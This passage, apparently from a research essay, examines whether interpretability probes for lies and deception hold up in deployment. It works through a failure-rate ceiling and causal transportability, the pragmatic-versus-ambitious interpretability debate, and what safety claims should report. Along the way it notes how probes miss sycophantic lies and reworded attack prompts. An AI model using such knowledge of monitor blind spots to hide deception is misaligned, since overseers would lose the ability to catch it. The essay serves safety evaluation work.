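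Even a probe that works across many settings may not have found what the model uses. When Ying and colleagues pushed a model's activations along the direction that worked for all kinds of truth, the model performed slightly worse, whereas directions specific to one kind of truth raised its confidence in correct answers. The general direction may therefore only correlate with what the model uses to answer correctly.

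### A ceiling on failures

Suppose testing shows that a model fails on fewer than 1% of the kinds of input that researchers have tested, and that 5% of inputs in deployment are of untested kinds. The tests guarantee nothing about those inputs, so the worst case is that the model fails on all of them. If $q$ is the untested share, $p$ the highest possible failure rate on tested kinds and $u$ the highest possible rate on untested kinds, then the overall failure rate $F$ satisfies

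$$F \le (1-q)\,p + q\,u = 0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 100\% = 5.95\%$$

Of the 5.95 percentage points, 5 come from assuming that every untested input fails. That assumption can be close to correct, since one probe missed 99.6% of the AdvBench requests.

| Change | New ceiling |
|---|---|
| Show that fewer than 0.1% of tested kinds fail, instead of 1% | 5.10% |
| Test enough new kinds to halve the untested share | 3.48% |
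| Show that at most 20% of untested kinds fail | 1.95% |

More tests of the same kind barely lower the ceiling. Testing new kinds of input helps more, as long as the failure rate on them is also below 1%. The safety argument tries to achieve the last row with internal evidence. To be useful, an account of the mechanism has to justify a limit below 100% on the failure rate in new conditions, though the limit needn't be zero. None of the studies above gives a way to calculate one.

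The ceiling also assumes that the untested share stays at 5%. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but an attacker could choose to send only untested kinds of input. The guaranteed ceiling for those requests is then 100%.

### Which differences matter

Joshi and colleagues suggest using causal transportability to decide when a conclusion carries over to a new setting. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed this theory to determine when the results of an experiment in one population can be used to calculate the effect in another. In the simplest case, the two settings differ only in how common the values of some variable $z$ are. Then

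$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here $do(x)$ means setting $x$ by intervention, and $P$ and $P^*$ refer to the experimental setting and the new one. The formula takes the experiment's effect for each value of $z$ and weights it by how common that value is in the new setting.

For example, suppose an intervention on a model's activations makes it refuse 98% of harmful requests in short prompts and 80% in long ones. If 90% of the test prompts were short, the overall refusal rate in testing was 96.2%. If only half the prompts in deployment are short, the expected rate is 89%. A company can calculate this from the lengths of its deployment prompts, without labelling any refusals.

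To use the formula, researchers need to know which differences between the settings affect the outcome and which relations stay the same. They record this in a causal diagram that marks every variable whose causes may differ. The calculation can fail if deployment includes values of $z$ that the experiment didn't cover, such as prompts in a new language, because there is no measured effect to reweight. It can also fail if the settings differ in something the researchers left out. For example, the 80% may be wrong if the long prompts in the tests were novels and those in deployment are computer code.

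A network with fixed weights has an unusual advantage here because its internal equations don't change between testing and deployment. If the software and settings also stay the same, any systematic difference must come from the inputs. $z$ could be the whole prompt, but the formula would then be correct and useless, because most prompts in deployment are new. Researchers need a short list of features that captures everything relevant about a prompt. A deep account of the mechanism helps provide that list by turning background conditions into variables. For example, if it shows that a circuit's output depends on the distance between two names and not on which names they are, a researcher can measure distances in deployment and ignore the names.

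Further training changes the equations. Ying and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. In Llama-70B, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before that training and 0.62 after it. Reweighting the inputs could not have corrected for this drop, because the equations themselves had changed.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

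Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to seek this kind of deeper account. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues for pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers work on real models, choose tasks with measurable results, and accept partial understanding if it helps. Nanda once hoped for more but now doubts that researchers can reach a deep and reliable understanding of large models. Leo Gao, of OpenAI, defends ambitious interpretability, a long-term attempt to find circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a model's behaviour. Gao expects such an understanding to carry over better when models change.

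The ambitious side's best argument is the record of probes, which can do extremely well on the measure researchers chose and then fail on the next dataset, with no sign of this in their scores. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue against relying on measurable proxies alone, because causal analysis is needed to specify when success on a proxy should generalize. Huang and colleagues' results also support this side, because the methods based on a known mechanism performed better under most of the changes.

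The pragmatic side can point to Gemini, for which Kramár and colleagues made a probe that worked on very long prompts. They tried different designs and tested each on realistic changes, without finding any circuit. Ambitious methods have yet to deliver anything similar for a behaviour this complex. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao concedes that every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest measures the field can devise. Gao proposes using weaker measures for now, making them gradually stricter, and giving more credit to rigorous papers even if their results look no more impressive than earlier ones.

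Critics doubt that ambitious interpretability research will lead to reliable understanding. Proving that a circuit account is complete may be impossible for a large network, and they argue that self-repair and attention heads that push against the right answer make even a good informal argument hard in practice. If ambitious researchers settle for approximate accounts, it is unclear how their work differs from pragmatic research. Some critics still want ambitious research to continue, because they think it is more likely to apply to future systems that are very different from today's.

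In Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, a deeper account is one that holds under more changes, so deeper understanding generalizes better by definition. The two sides disagree about whether researchers can get such an account of deception, or of anything else as complicated, before they need it. The existing evidence doesn't settle this, because Huang and colleagues tested tasks whose mechanisms others had already found, and Google's researchers knew in advance that prompts would get longer. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same model and the same amount of time, then test their methods on changes that neither side chose.

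### What a safety claim should report

A company that relies on internal evidence should first state the relation it found and whether it found it by intervening on the model or only by observing a correlation. It should also say how it knows the examples were labelled correctly. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model recheck which responses were lies, about 25% of the labels changed. For models trained to deceive, the company should give evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said.

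Results should be reported separately for each kind of input, because an average can hide a kind on which the detector nearly always fails. They should include the share of failures caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, with the threshold chosen on other data. AUROC alone isn't enough, since one probe ranked lies well but caught none of them. Small errors in setting the threshold matter too. Cooney and colleagues found one in the code for a well-known deception probe, and correcting it lowered the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73%.

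The company should then list the known differences between testing and deployment, and give evidence that each one doesn't matter or that the company has corrected for it. It should estimate what share of real inputs are of untested kinds, and calculate the ceiling counting all of those as failures. If it claims a lower ceiling because of what it knows about the mechanism, it should state the limit it assumes for untested inputs and why. It should also say what observation in deployment would show that the relation no longer holds, and who is looking for it.

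For the best Gemini probe in the table above, such a claim might begin: "In tests on cyberattack requests, the probe missed 9% of short attacks, 3% of very long ones, 26% of those spread over several turns and 42% of those rewritten to avoid detection." To turn these figures into an overall miss rate, Google would need to know how common each kind of attack is in real use. That rate would still exclude any kind of attack Google hadn't tested.
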